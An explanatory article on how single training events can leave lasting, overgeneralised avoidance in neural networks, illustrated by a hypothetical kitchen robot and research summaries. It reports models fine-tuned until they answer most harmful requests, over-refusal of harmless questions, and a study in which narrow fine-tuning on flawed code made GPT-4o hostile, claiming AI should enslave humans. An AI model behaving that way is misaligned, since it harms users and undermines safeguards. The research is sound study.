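# Lasting fear-like responses in neural networks after a single training event, and why they are hard to remove

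## What is a fear-like response in a neural network?

A fear-like response in a neural network is a learned threat-related reaction, such as avoidance or refusal, to a cue that training linked to a bad outcome. A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a camera image or a question, into an output through layers of simple calculations. A household robot controlled by a neural network might reach across a hot stove, damage its gripper, and receive a large penalty from its training program. It might then stop entering that kitchen and every other one, even those with cold stoves, when it only needed to learn to keep its gripper away from hot plates. This habit would be hard to remove, partly because a robot that never enters a kitchen gathers no evidence that most kitchens are safe.

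The robot is a made-up example, and calling its response "fear-like" is not a claim about what it feels. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux argues for the same restraint with animals in *As soon as there was life, there was danger* (LeDoux, 2022). He wants to keep "fear" for the conscious feeling and use "threat" and "defence" when discussing behaviour or bodily reactions. Part of his evidence is that threatening images shown too briefly for a person to notice still activate the amygdala, a brain region involved in defensive reactions, and produce bodily responses, while the person reports no fear. Some researchers disagree and hold that the same deep brain circuits produce both the defence and the feeling. An observer can count how often the robot turns back at a kitchen door without settling this disagreement.

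### How training changes a network

A network's weights are the numbers that determine what it does with an input. Training sets them, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. The robot avoids kitchens because a very large number of weights act together on the camera image, not because someone wrote "avoid kitchens" as a rule.

The loss is a score for how badly the network did on a training example. The training program calculates how much the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and the list of these rates of change is the gradient. A gradient step then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

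The learning rate sets how far they move. In the simplest form of training the rule for each weight is:

new weight = old weight − (learning rate × slope)

If a weight is 0.40 and the slope of the loss is 2, one training step at a learning rate of 0.01 lowers the weight to 0.38, and one at a rate of 0.1 lowers it to 0.20. A steeper slope also makes the step larger, so one example with a very large loss can change a network a lot in a single step. Many training programs cap or rescale the step for this reason.

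Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network on a smaller set of data. A company might take a language model, a network trained to predict the next word in large amounts of text, and fine-tune it on a few thousand examples of polite refusals. Fine-tuning uses the same steps as the earlier training but starts from the weights that training produced.

The robot instead learns by reinforcement learning. An agent (a system that acts over many steps) tries actions and receives rewards or penalties, and the training program adjusts the agent's weights to make actions that led to higher rewards more likely. Nobody has to show the agent the right action, but it learns directly only from the actions it tries.

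Reinforcement learning adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The robot's policy might send it through the kitchen door nine times in ten before the accident and once in a thousand afterwards. In a modern agent the policy is usually a neural network, so changing the policy means changing the network's weights.

Many such agents also have a replay buffer, a store of past experience that the training program repeatedly draws on. The robot burns its gripper once, but the record of the burn may be used in hundreds of gradient steps. "One event" can therefore mean one accident in the world or one update to the weights. The term "training event" covers the single example, the large update or the short round of training that produced a response, so careful researchers state which one they mean.

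### Conditioning, avoidance and the single shock

The rest of the vocabulary comes from the study of animals. Conditioning is learning that ties a cue to an outcome. *Emotional Learning* (Maren, 2008) divides the laboratory procedures that use unpleasant outcomes into two classes. In Pavlovian conditioning, the experimenter delivers a cue, such as a tone, and then a shock, regardless of what the animal does. The standard early example is Little Albert, an infant whom Watson and Rayner taught to fear a white rat in 1920 by striking an iron bar behind him over several trials. In instrumental conditioning, the shock depends on the animal's own behaviour.

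Avoidance belongs to the instrumental class. A rat shows active avoidance when it does something to prevent a shock, such as crossing to the other half of a box when a signal comes on. It shows passive avoidance when it holds back, such as by staying in a lit compartment after being shocked for entering a dark one. The robot at the kitchen door shows passive avoidance, and a language model that withholds an answer it could give behaves in a similar way. The distinction matters for any cure because an avoiding animal has some control over whether it meets the danger again, whereas in a Pavlovian experiment the experimenter can present the tone again whatever the rat does. Maren adds that avoidance tasks teach the animal several things at once, including that the cue predicts the shock and that its own act brings the shock on. A treatment that weakens one of these links may therefore leave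 the other in place.

In animals, one strong pairing of a place with a shock can be enough to produce a fear response. Bevins, McPhee and colleagues (1997), in *Converging Evidence for One-Trial Context Fear Conditioning With an Immediate Shock*, ran four experiments on 208 rats. Some rats received a single two-second shock in a small chamber, and the next day the experimenters put them back for five minutes with a doorway open to a second chamber. After one shock of 1.0 milliamp, the rats froze more and moved between the chambers less than rats that had not been shocked there. One shock of 0.5 milliamps still produced fear if it came two minutes after the rat entered. If the weaker shock came within seconds of entry, it had no effect in one experiment and only increased droppings in another.

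In the same rats, one shock produced a clear fear response by several measures but no measurable avoidance of the place where it happened. The experimenters recorded how long each rat spent on the side where it had been shocked, and the shock made no reliable difference to that time. A rat that freezes stays where it is, so evidence of a fear response is not automatically evidence of avoidance.

Earlier experience of the place matters too. In *Functional Imaging of Stimulus Convergence in Amygdalar Neurons during Pavlovian Fear Conditioning*, rats that had time to explore a new chamber before a single shock froze for about 72 per cent of the following four minutes. Rats that had spent a lot of time in the chamber on earlier occasions froze for about 42 per cent, and rats shocked the instant they arrived froze for about 6 per cent. Animals can learn fear in one trial, which the methods review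 *Sound check, stage design and screen plot* counts among the attractions of the procedure, but this depends on the strength of the shock, its timing, and what the animal already knew. The nearest counterparts in a network are probably the size of the update, the other examples around it, and the state of the weights beforehand, but this analogy needs to be tested in networks.

Generalisation is the spread of a learned response to cues that resemble the original. *Humans display interindividual differences in the latent mechanisms underlying fear generalization behaviour* gives the example of a person who is wary of other dogs after being bitten by one. Experimenters might show people a circle of a certain size followed by a shock, and then show them circles of other sizes. The response usually weakens as the cues become less like the original. *The impact of inherently aversive contexts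 on visuocortical processing of generalized threat* lists skin conductance, heart rate and the strength of the startle reflex as bodily measures of the response.

Fear can also spread between things that don't look alike. According to *Excessive generalization of pain-related avoidance behavior*, fear of a painful movement can spread to other movements with the same purpose or in the same category, such as gardening. Some spread is useful because it saves an animal from having to learn about every dog or stove from scratch. It becomes overgeneralisation when the response reaches harmless cases that only slightly resemble the original. For example, a robot has overgeneralised if it avoids all kitchens when it only needs to avoid hot plates.

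Extinction is the decline of a learned response when the cue keeps appearing without the bad outcome. *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* (Anderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual human experiment. One cue comes with a shock and a second cue never does, and the experimenters count the learning as successful only if people respond to the first and not to the second. Then both cues appear repeatedly without a shock until the response fades, although it can return later. Exposure therapy for phobias works on this principle. Its counterpart for a network is exposure training, in which the network is trained on the avoided cue with harmless outcomes. A second cue would also be useful in experiments on networks, because a robot that turns back at both kitchens and bathrooms may have learned nothing about kitchens in particular.

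### Lasting states, in-context states and the fresh start

One robot might avoid a kitchen because training has changed its weights. Another, which runs on a language model, might avoid it with unchanged weights because its context includes a record of what happened at the stove. The context is the text the model is given, which consists of the conversation so far, its instructions, and any notes or history that the surrounding software has loaded. *When can an AI agent serve as a model of human psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) points out that, unless an experimenter intervenes inside the model, a reply depends only on the weights, the context, and a random draw among the options those two leave open. A response that persists from one reply to the next must therefore come from the weights or the context.

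A fear-like response can be an in-context state or a lasting state, and starting a new conversation with nothing carried over shows which it is. If the response disappears, it was an in-context state produced by the text of the earlier conversation, whereas a lasting state survives because it is held in the weights. In one example of an in-context state, Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, a clinical anxiety questionnaire. Its score moved from the range for low or no anxiety into the range for high anxiety when a story of a car accident or a military ambush came before the questions. The weights had not changed, so a new conversation without the story would have begun from the old baseline.

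The test can mislead if the fresh start is incomplete. Many systems write notes to themselves and load them at every start, so a robot may seem to remember the stove in a new conversation only because it has just read its notes. Schulz and Scheuber count such notes as context, and a proper fresh start leaves them out. For an agent that reads no text, the nearest equivalent is a new episode with any short-term memory cleared. If the agent is still in training, its replay buffer also carries over, but the buffer does not affect how the agent behaves at the door until the next training update.

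A reset returns some or all of the weights to new starting values. People also loosely call a fresh start a "reset", but a fresh start only opens a new conversation. It leaves the weights unchanged, so there is no reason to expect it to remove a lasting state.

Schulz and Scheuber distinguish a machine's abilities, which are what it can do when the situation calls for it, from its dispositions, which are what it does when its abilities are intact. Avoidance here is a disposition, because the robot could still cross the kitchen and fetch a cup but doesn't. If the accident or the training after it damaged the robot's ability to steer through narrow doors, the robot would also stay out of kitchens, and an observer who recorded only its absence couldn't tell the two cases apart. Studies of harm to a network's ability to learn are relevant to the subject, but they are not studies of avoidance.

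### Three routes into a machine

How a state entered the network matters, as well as where it is located. Schulz and Scheuber distinguish three routes. A state enters by description when it is named, described or shown in the input, as when someone tells the robot that kitchens are dangerous or fine-tunes it on examples of robots refusing to enter them. It enters by consequences when it follows from the results of the machine's own actions and is not named in the input, as happened at the stove. It enters by perturbation when an experimenter edits the weights directly or alters the network's internal activity while it runs, much as a physiologist might lesion an animal's brain.

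Whether a network acquires a fear-like state from a description or from consequences does not by itself determine how long the state lasts. A description in the context is gone when a new session starts, but fine-tuning on the same description can leave a lasting state. Similarly, a failed action may lead to a weight update, or it may only leave an error message in the context for the model to read on its next step.

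An experiment on people shows why it matters how a fear was learned, even when the behaviour looks the same. Olsson and Phelps, as described by Schulz and Scheuber, taught three groups to fear a face. One group received a shock after seeing the face, one watched another person receive the shock, and one was only told that the face predicted a shock. When the face was plainly visible, all three groups had the same skin conductance response. When it appeared too briefly to see consciously, only the groups that had felt or watched the shock responded.

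Language models pose a further difficulty that rats do not. They have been trained on a great deal of writing about burns, phobias and frightened people, so they can produce a frightened person's behaviour by continuing a familiar kind of text. Schulz and Scheuber propose a control for states that training has put into the weights. The experimenter takes a copy of the model from before the training and gives it the training examples, or an account of the training history, as text. If this "told copy" shows the same change, a description alone is enough to produce the result. If it does not, and the copy has shown on a separate task that it can use such a description, then the training had an effect that the description did not. The control cannot rule out every other explanation. For instance, training by rewards might strengthen a timid character that the model had already learned from fiction.

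### A chain of separate claims

The full pattern in the story of the robot is a chain of four claims:

1. One training event produced the response.
2. The change is lasting.
3. The response has spread to harmless cases.
4. The response survives resets, retraining and exposure.

Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because none follows from the one before. After fine-tuning, a model might permanently refuse one exact request but answer similar requests normally. A single large update might disrupt all of a network's behaviour, and an hour of ordinary training might then fully reverse the disruption.

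Showing that the event caused the response requires a comparison, which is harder to set up with animals than with networks. Animal experimenters have often used tones and shocks that never coincide as a neutral control, but *Sound check, stage design and screen plot* notes that mice may learn from this that the tone means safety. With a network, a researcher can make an exact copy and put only one of the two through the event. Most of the 43 studies in Schulz and Scheuber's audit used some form of this control. Even identical copies make random choices, so the comparison has to run over many trials. It is also worth training another copy for the same number of steps on neutral material, to check that the bad outcome made the difference and not the extra training.

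Testing the second claim requires a fresh start without the notes and memory files. If the network passes this test, the change is in its weights. The test does not show that the change would outlast further training, which the fourth claim covers.

To show that the response has spread beyond the original event, a researcher has to test the network on a range of cases, from near copies of the original to things that share only a category with it. The distant cases must be harmless, because a robot that avoids a second hot stove is behaving sensibly. The researcher also needs to know that unrelated skills are intact, since a network with general damage will do badly everywhere, including in kitchens.

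The fourth is three claims, because each treatment does something different to a network. A reset replaces weights, retraining adjusts them using new examples, and exposure training presents the particular cue again with a harmless outcome. A response might survive any one of these but be removed by another. The timing of the test also matters, because a response that is absent straight after treatment may return later.

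No single study appears to have shown all four claims in one network. The evidence comes from separate studies of game-playing agents that lose the ability to learn, language models that refuse harmless questions, and models that behave badly in general after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Combining support for different claims from these studies would not show that any one network has a phobia, because the results come from different networks and sometimes involve different behaviours, only some of which are avoidance.

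## How much can one training event change a network?

One gradient step usually changes a network very little. The change is greater when the step size is large or the network's prediction was far from the outcome. A single example can also have a big effect if the training program repeats it often enough. How long the change lasts depends mostly on what the network trains on afterwards.

### The effect of one gradient step

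Suppose the robot's network gives each camera image a score for entering the room ahead, and the training program takes one step on the image of the kitchen with the hot stove. The step moves each weight by

change in weight = −(learning rate) × (error signal) × (sensitivity of the score to that weight)

This is the ordinary training rule with the slope split into two parts. The error signal is the rate at which the loss rises as the score rises, so it is positive if the score was too high. The sensitivity is the rate at which the score changes as that weight changes.

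The score for a second kitchen depends on the same weights, so it moves too. Each weight contributes its own change multiplied by the second score's sensitivity to it, and adding up the contributions gives

change in second score ≈ −(learning rate) × (error signal) × (overlap)

The overlap is the product of the two scores' sensitivities to each weight, summed over all the weights. In a network with three weights, the first kitchen's score might have sensitivities of 2, 1 and 0, and the second kitchen's 1, 1 and 3. Their overlap is (2 × 1) + (1 × 1) + (0 × 3) = 3. With a learning rate of 0.1 and an error signal of 4, the step lowers the second kitchen's score by 1.2, although the robot has never been there. The first kitchen's score falls by 2.0, because its overlap with itself is 5. A bathroom with sensitivities of 0, 0 and 5 has no overlap with the first kitchen, so its score stays the same.

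A language model's output is a list of probabilities, one for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), so its formula needs an extra factor. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, developed this way of analysing fine-tuning, and *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the one-step effect in this form:

change in log-probabilities on x′ = −η × A × K × G + remainder

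The learning rate is η, the error signal is G, and K is the overlap, now with an entry for every pair of possible tokens. The factor A is needed because probabilities must add up to one, so raising the probability of one token lowers that of others. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) explains that these effects add up over the tokens of an answer. According to earlier work cited in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, the first token of a reply matters most for refusals because every later token depends on it. A small change in the probability of opening with "Sorry" can therefore change the whole reply.

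The remainder, which is the part of the change that the simple formula misses, grows with the square of the learning rate. Doubling the rate doubles the main effect but roughly quadruples the remainder. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) notes that the usual cap on large gradients limits the remainder. It also notes that the overlap hardly changes during training if a network is very wide and its learning rate is small, and that in language-model fine-tuning the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable. Under those conditions it is reasonable to add up the effects of many small steps. The formula is least reliable for a single very large update, which is the case that looks most like a phobia. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, compares this style of theory to physics because it aims for useful approximations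 rather than strict guarantees.

### What makes the effect large

The size of the error signal depends on the loss. An agent that predicts future reward often trains on the squared difference between its prediction and the outcome, so a bigger penalty produces a bigger error signal, with no upper limit. If the robot predicted a reward of 10 and got −100, its prediction was off by 110.

In language models, by contrast, a more surprising token hardly strengthens the push from a single training step beyond a certain point. With the usual loss, the error signal for the correct next token is its predicted probability minus one. The size of this signal is 0.1 if the model gave the token a probability of 0.9, 0.999 if the probability was one in a thousand, and 0.99999 if it was one in a hundred thousand.

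The optimiser, the part of the training program that turns gradients into steps, can also limit the effect of a single extreme event. Adam, a very common optimiser, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. At its standard settings, one enormous gradient moves a weight only a few times further than a typical step.

Repetition gets around these limits because the steps add up. Each repeat changes the network less than the last, because the error shrinks as the network learns the example, but an example that starts out very surprising leaves more room for further steps. In agents with a replay buffer, the amount of repetition can depend on when the event happens. If the buffer holds 1,000 records and each update draws 32 at random, the record of the burn comes up about once in 31 updates. With a million records, it comes up about once in 31,000. An early accident can therefore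 be repeated far more than a late one, and some agents do overtrain on their early experience.

### Learning from one example in language models

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, measured how training on a single text changes a language model. They used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to generate 1,320 short texts, ranging from plain facts to scrambled nonsense, each with one of 12 keywords such as "vermilion" or "electrician". In a separate experiment for each text, they substituted it for one of the eight examples in every batch for 20 to 40 consecutive batches of otherwise ordinary training. They used models from three families, PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama.

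One text claimed that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model also gave vermilion as the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin. The researchers call this priming. They measure it by how many times more probable the keyword (here, "vermilion") becomes after openings that share the text's theme but are otherwise unrelated to it, such as "The color of the sand typically is". The effect was much weaker, though still present, after openings on other themes, such as jobs or countries.

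Keywords that surprised the model more before training tended to spread more afterwards. Priming usually followed if the model had given the keyword a probability below about one in a thousand in its original sentence, and there was very little priming above that level. The pattern appeared after only three presentations of a text, spaced 20 batches apart. To test whether surprise was the cause, Sun and colleagues rewrote 48 of the texts that caused the most priming so that they led up to the keyword more gently, for example by mentioning a "bright red-orange color" before "vermilion". This cut the priming score by a median of 75 per cent in PaLM 2 and 50 per cent in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original text. Plain rewording reduced priming less, so the extra wording alone probably doesn't explain the result.

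The one-step formula does not fully explain why surprise matters so much, because the error signal is already almost as large as possible at a probability of one in a thousand. Surprise might instead act over repeated training steps, because the model has more to learn before it knows the text. Sun and colleagues checked a version of this idea by tracking the first five gradient steps. Priming rose together with memorisation of the text in PaLM 2, but not in Llama or Gemma. They say they still do not understand the mechanism.

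When they cancelled the largest 8 per cent of the changes to PaLM 2's weights, the median priming score fell by 96 per cent, while memorisation stayed largely intact. When they put the same texts in the model's context instead of training on them, the link between surprise and priming was much weaker. These experiments are good evidence that a little training on one text can change answers to unrelated questions. However, the experiments measured word choice and involved no bad outcome or avoidance, and the researchers tested the models straight after training.

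A study of refusals examined something closer to a fear-like response. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, began with chat models that normally refuse harmful requests and fine-tuned them on 100 examples of harmful answers. Llama 3.1 8B went from answering 1.5 per cent of harmful test requests to answering 95.5 per cent. They then trained it for ten passes on one more example, a question about bypassing security checks followed by a short refusal. After that, it answered none of the harmful test requests, which were not in the training data.

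The same treatment worked on other models. Mistral 7B went from answering 98.5 per cent of the harmful requests to answering 16.4 per cent, and Qwen2.5 7B went from 98.8 to 10.0 per cent. All three models ended up refusing slightly more of these requests than they had before the harmful training. Their scores on ordinary tasks hardly changed, so they had not lost their general abilities.

One example can have a broad effect because an update that teaches a model to refuse one request pushes many of the same weights as an update for another request. Zhang and colleagues compared the main directions of the gradient from one general refusal with those from a large set of refusals. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement, most scores were between 0.83 and 0.94. The choice of example still mattered. In Llama 2, general refusals reduced the share of harmful requests answered to between 0 and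 0.3 per cent, while a refusal about malware left it at 16.4 per cent.

This experiment restored a response that the model had learned in earlier training, which is probably much easier than creating a new one. The main tests also used harmful requests, which a model should refuse. A good score on maths or database queries doesn't show whether the model now refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous. The result therefore supports the claim that training on one example can have widespread effects, but it gives little evidence about overgeneralisation.

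Reinforcement learning on one example can also greatly improve a model's performance. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small maths model, on a single problem about wind pressure on a sail. The best single example raised the model's accuracy on a test of 500 maths problems from 36.0 to 73.6 per cent, the same as training on a set of 1,209 examples that included it.

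The model trained on only one example, but it attempted that example many times. The training program copied the problem 128 times to fill each batch and sampled eight answers to each copy, for a total of 1,024 attempts per training step. Accuracy on other problems kept improving long after the model had mastered the training problem, and signs of overfitting appeared only after about 1,400 steps, or more than 1.4 million attempts.

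Much of the gain also seems to come from abilities the model already had. It could nearly solve the sail problem before training. Wang and colleagues found that for some examples, most of the improvement may have come from better answer formatting. Rewarding the model only for more varied output, regardless of whether its answers were right, raised its accuracy by 27.4 percentage points.

How far such gains spread depends on the task. In *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026), training on a single well-chosen maths problem also improved performance in physics, chemistry and biology. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), training on one logic puzzle helped with puzzles of the same type but not with other types. The model learned nothing from a puzzle it never solved, because the training method scores each attempt relative to the others in its group, and attempts that all fail get the same score. A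 penalty given to every attempt would have no effect for the same reason, so under this method a model can learn to avoid a disaster only if some of its attempts avoid it.

### Why agents forget rare disasters

A single accident seems to have much less effect when an agent keeps training. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) showed that agents can learn to avoid a disaster, forget what they learned, and then run into it again. The paper studied deep Q-networks, neural networks that predict the total future reward from each available action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest prediction.

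Their simplest test was a game called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a hill that slopes upward to the right, at a position between 0 and 1, and moves about 0.01 left or right on each turn. Standing higher earns more reward, but a player who steps past either end falls off, and the game ends. The best strategy is to climb and turn back near the top. The network soon learned this strategy, but as training continued it switched to always moving right, and the player fell again.

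The agent's success caused the problem. Once the agent avoids the edge, falls become a tiny share of its experience, and the replay buffer eventually discards the old ones. A buffer that keeps everything still dilutes them, but more slowly. A very large penalty doesn't solve the problem either, because it has no effect once the buffer has discarded the record of it.

The one-step formula helps to explain why the avoidance fades even when nothing directly contradicts it. Positions near the edge overlap with safe positions further down, where moving right is rewarded. Each update at a safe position can therefore also raise the predicted value of moving right at the edge, and there is no recent fall to lower it again. An agent that stored a separate value for every position in a table would not have this problem, because changing one entry would not change the others.

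Lipton and colleagues added a second network, the fear model, to predict the probability that a disaster would follow within a set number of steps. After each disaster, the program saved the states just before it in a permanent danger buffer and the earlier states from that game in a safe buffer. The fear model trained on equal numbers of states from each buffer, so danger states stayed common in its training data even if disasters became rare in the game.

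The fear model's prediction then lowered the value that the main network was trying to learn:

target = reward + best predicted future value − (fear factor × predicted danger)

The fear factor, which sets the strength of the penalty, was 40 in Adventure Seeker. If a move earned 0.9, the best future value was 30, and the predicted danger was 0.5, the target would fall from 30.9 to 10.9. The warning covered the five steps before a fall, so the penalty applied while the agent could still turn back.

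With this addition, every agent in Adventure Seeker stopped falling within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, ordinary agents ended up failing at a constant rate, and agents with a fear model did far better. They needed a warning period of 20 steps, because with five steps the agent in some runs learned of the danger too late to save the pole. In three Atari video games, the fear model improved every score. It also reduced the number of lives lost in Asteroids, but in Seaquest the agent lost lives about as often as before.

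Lipton and colleagues showed the main network more of its past disasters, but the agent did no better than the ordinary one. This led them to think that the agent also needs to learn about the danger zone leading up to a disaster.

They also proved that if every reward lies between 0 and 1 and the best strategy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in the danger zone, the fear penalty reduces the average reward by at most the fear factor times ε. With a fear factor of 40 and ε of 0.001, the loss is at most 0.04. If the agent needs to spend a tenth of its time there, the limit is 4, which guarantees nothing because rewards can't exceed 1. A household robot that has to work in kitchens would have this problem if its danger zone included every kitchen.

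These were small networks in simple games, so the speed of forgetting may be very different in current systems. But the experiments did study real avoidance, and they are evidence against the idea that one accident normally has a permanent effect. The agents had many accidents, and their avoidance lasted only when training kept reusing a permanent record of the danger.

### A step that training may not reverse

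A single large training step sometimes does damage that further training cannot easily repair. The best-known case involves the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a small component that many networks contain in large numbers. It multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant called the bias, and outputs the result if it is positive or zero if it is negative.

A unit with one input that always lies between 0 and 1, a weight of 0.5 and a bias of 0.2 outputs 0.7 when the input is 1. If a training example with this input gives an error signal of 10 at the output, one step with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers both the weight and the bias by 1, to −0.5 and −0.8. Every possible input then gives a negative result, which the unit outputs as zero. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weight would fall only to 0.4 and the bias to 0.1, and the unit would still work.

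Gradient descent cannot repair the dead unit. Small changes to its weight and bias leave its output at zero, so their gradient is zero and training does not change them. *Pushing the envelope in deep visual recognition for mobile platforms* (2017) describes how one large gradient can leave a unit with zero output on all the data. *Synaptic Stripping* (2023) suggests that large updates are perhaps the most common cause, and adds that optimisers which adapt the step size can make the jumps worse. According to *Deep Learning Activation Functions* (2024), a large negative bias also raises the risk. It recommends variants such as the leaky ReLU, whose slope is not zero for negative inputs.

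"Permanently dead" is often too strong a description. According to *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024), the zero gradient makes recovery difficult but not impossible, because earlier layers can still change and send the unit inputs that switch it back on. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) goes further, saying that inactive ReLUs are common at individual steps but rarely stay inactive throughout training.

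A dead unit affects the network whether or not there is a stove in the picture, so it is a small loss of ability rather than a fear-like response.

### When one event lasts

The simplest way for a change to last is for training to stop, which leaves even a weak response in place. This happens when a company fine-tunes a model briefly and then releases it, as it did with the models tested by Sun and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues.

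If training continues, the change usually starts to fade. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) tracked facts inserted into a model's training data and found that forgetting fits a power law, happening quickly at first and then more slowly. Facts presented in several different wordings faded more slowly than facts repeated word for word, and small batches sped up forgetting. This suggests that a fear-like response would last longer if it came from several varied accounts of an accident than from the same number of identical copies, although the experiment tested facts, not avoidance.

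Further training can weaken a model's refusals even when nothing in the training data encourages harmful answers. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the original Llama 3.1 on ordinary database queries, the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 1.5 to 18.5 per cent. Training on summaries of conversations raised it to 30.9 per cent. Those refusals came from extensive safety training, so there is little reason to expect a refusal learned from one example to survive later updates any better.

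A response is more likely to persist if later examples barely overlap with it, or if a replay buffer or a permanent danger store keeps returning the event to training. The robot's avoidance would probably last if its makers froze its weights soon after the burn. It would probably fade if the robot kept training in other rooms where going through the door led to reward, once the record of the burn had dropped out of its buffer.

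## Why does the response spread to harmless situations?

A response spreads because training ties it to the features present during the event, and harmless situations share many of those features. After a single burn, the training program has no information about whether the hot plate, the worktop or the tiled floor caused it, so it changes the weights for all of them.

### A worked example with two features

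A single logistic unit is enough to show the effect. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and converts the score into the probability that the robot avoids a room. Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The first is a worktop, which every kitchen has. The second is a glowing hot plate, which is found only in the kitchen where the robot burned its gripper. Both weights start at 0, so every score is 0 and the robot avoids every room with a probability of 0.5.

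The training program now takes one step on the accident, with "avoid" as the correct answer. With the usual loss for a logistic unit, the slope for each weight is

slope = (predicted probability − correct answer) × feature

"Avoid" counts as 1, so the slope is (0.5 − 1) × 1 = −0.5 for both weights. A learning rate of 8 raises each weight from 0 to 4, and a rate of 0.2 raises each to 0.1.

| Learning rate | Each weight after the step | Avoidance of the kitchen with the hot plate | Avoidance of a harmless kitchen |
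|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 0.9997 | 0.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

At either learning rate, the harmless kitchen's score rises half as far as the dangerous kitchen's, because it has one of the two features. After the small step, the robot is only slightly more cautious anywhere. After the large one, its probability of avoiding each kitchen is so close to 1 that it seems to treat them alike. It still enters the harmless kitchen about 54 times as often as the dangerous one, but the rates are only 1.8 and 0.03 per cent, so someone who watched 20 attempts at each door would probably see no entries. A researcher who records only whether the robot goes in could miss the difference in scores.

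The probability that the robot avoids a bathroom with neither feature stays at 0.5. However, most units also add a bias to every score. The same large step would raise the bias to 4 as well, and the probability would then be 0.98.

Including one harmless example in the same training step can prevent this spread. Suppose the example is a harmless kitchen with "enter" as the correct answer. The accident contributes a slope of −0.5 for the shared feature and the harmless kitchen contributes +0.5, so the weight for that feature stays at 0. The bias stays at 0 for the same reason. Only the weight for the hot plate changes, rising to 4. The robot now avoids the dangerous kitchen with a probability of 0.98 and enters the harmless one as often as before.

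A real network learns its features during earlier training, so two situations that look different to a person may share many features inside the network, and two that look similar may share few.

### Conditioning in an image network

In *Associative Emotional Learning in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Leem, Keil and colleagues (2026) adapted human conditioning experiments for a neural network. They used VGG-16, an image-recognition network, as the visual system and froze its weights. Its output went to a small "valence module", which rated each image from 1 (very unpleasant) to 9 (very pleasant). They also connected the early visual layers directly to this module, to model a proposed fast route in the brain. The researchers first trained the system on video frames and photographs that people had rated. Its ratings of new images then showed a moderate correlation with human ratings, of about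 0.4.

The researchers then paired patches of stripes with emotional photographs, always showing stripes at 45 degrees with one of 22 very unpleasant photographs and stripes at 135 degrees with one of 22 very pleasant ones. The patch and the photograph sat in different quarters of the same image, and the network had to give the photograph's rating. The network trained on the pairs 100 times, so this was not learning from a single exposure. The researchers repeated the experiment ten times with different random seeds.

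Before the pairing, the network rated both patches close to neutral, at 5.4 and 5.5. Afterwards, when each patch was shown alone, the network gave the 45-degree patch an average rating of 2.3 and the 135-degree patch 8.0. When the researchers shuffled the photographs' ratings, the patches did not acquire these values, so mere exposure to the patches was not enough to produce the change.

To measure generalisation, Leem and colleagues showed the network 13 orientations from 0 to 180 degrees in steps of 15, including 11 it had not seen in training. The unpleasant response was strongest at 45 degrees and weakened smoothly as the stripes turned away from that angle, and the pleasant response did the same around 135 degrees. The learning also spread across the image. In the three quarters of the image where the 45-degree patch had not appeared during training, its rating was between 3.0 and 4.0,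 still unpleasant but less so than in the trained position.

The network's internal activity also changed. In the last layer before the rating, the correlation between its responses to the unpleasant patch and the unpleasant photographs rose by 0.33, compared with 0.18 for the pleasant pair. The shortcut layers hardly changed. The researchers also trained a classifier to separate the internal patterns for unpleasant photographs from those for pleasant ones. In the last layer, it classified the patches correctly 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, although the results varied widely between runs.

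Another classifier could identify the angle of the stripes perfectly before conditioning but did no better than chance afterwards. Leem and colleagues conclude that an emotional code had effectively overwritten the information about orientation. This is probably too strong, because the network still gave the two patches very different ratings, so it must have been able to tell them apart. The classifier had been trained on the old internal patterns, so its failure shows only that those patterns had changed.

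This experiment supports the claim that a learned threat-related response spreads in a network according to similarity, much as it does in people. However, the network could only give ratings and could not avoid anything. The pleasant patch also acted as a contrasting example, which probably limited how far the unpleasant response spread. Leem and colleagues did not test extinction, which they list as a limitation.

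### Broad misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning

Language models can generalise much further than from one set of stripes to another. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an effect they first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every reply was code with a security flaw that the reply didn't mention. As they expected, the model then wrote insecure code in more than 80 per cent of new coding tasks.

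It also gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it claimed that artificial intelligence should enslave humans, and it gave violent advice in reply to ordinary questions. On a selected set of questions, it gave such answers 20 per cent of the time, whereas the original GPT-4o never did. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. The rate was about 50 per cent in the later GPT-4.1 and close to zero in weaker models.

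Comparison models trained on secure code did not show the effect, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the apparent intention behind the answers matters more than the code itself. In terms of the two-feature example, secretly flawed code has a specific feature (it is code) and a more general one (it is a way of harming the user). When the user asks for flawed code as teaching material, the general feature is absent.

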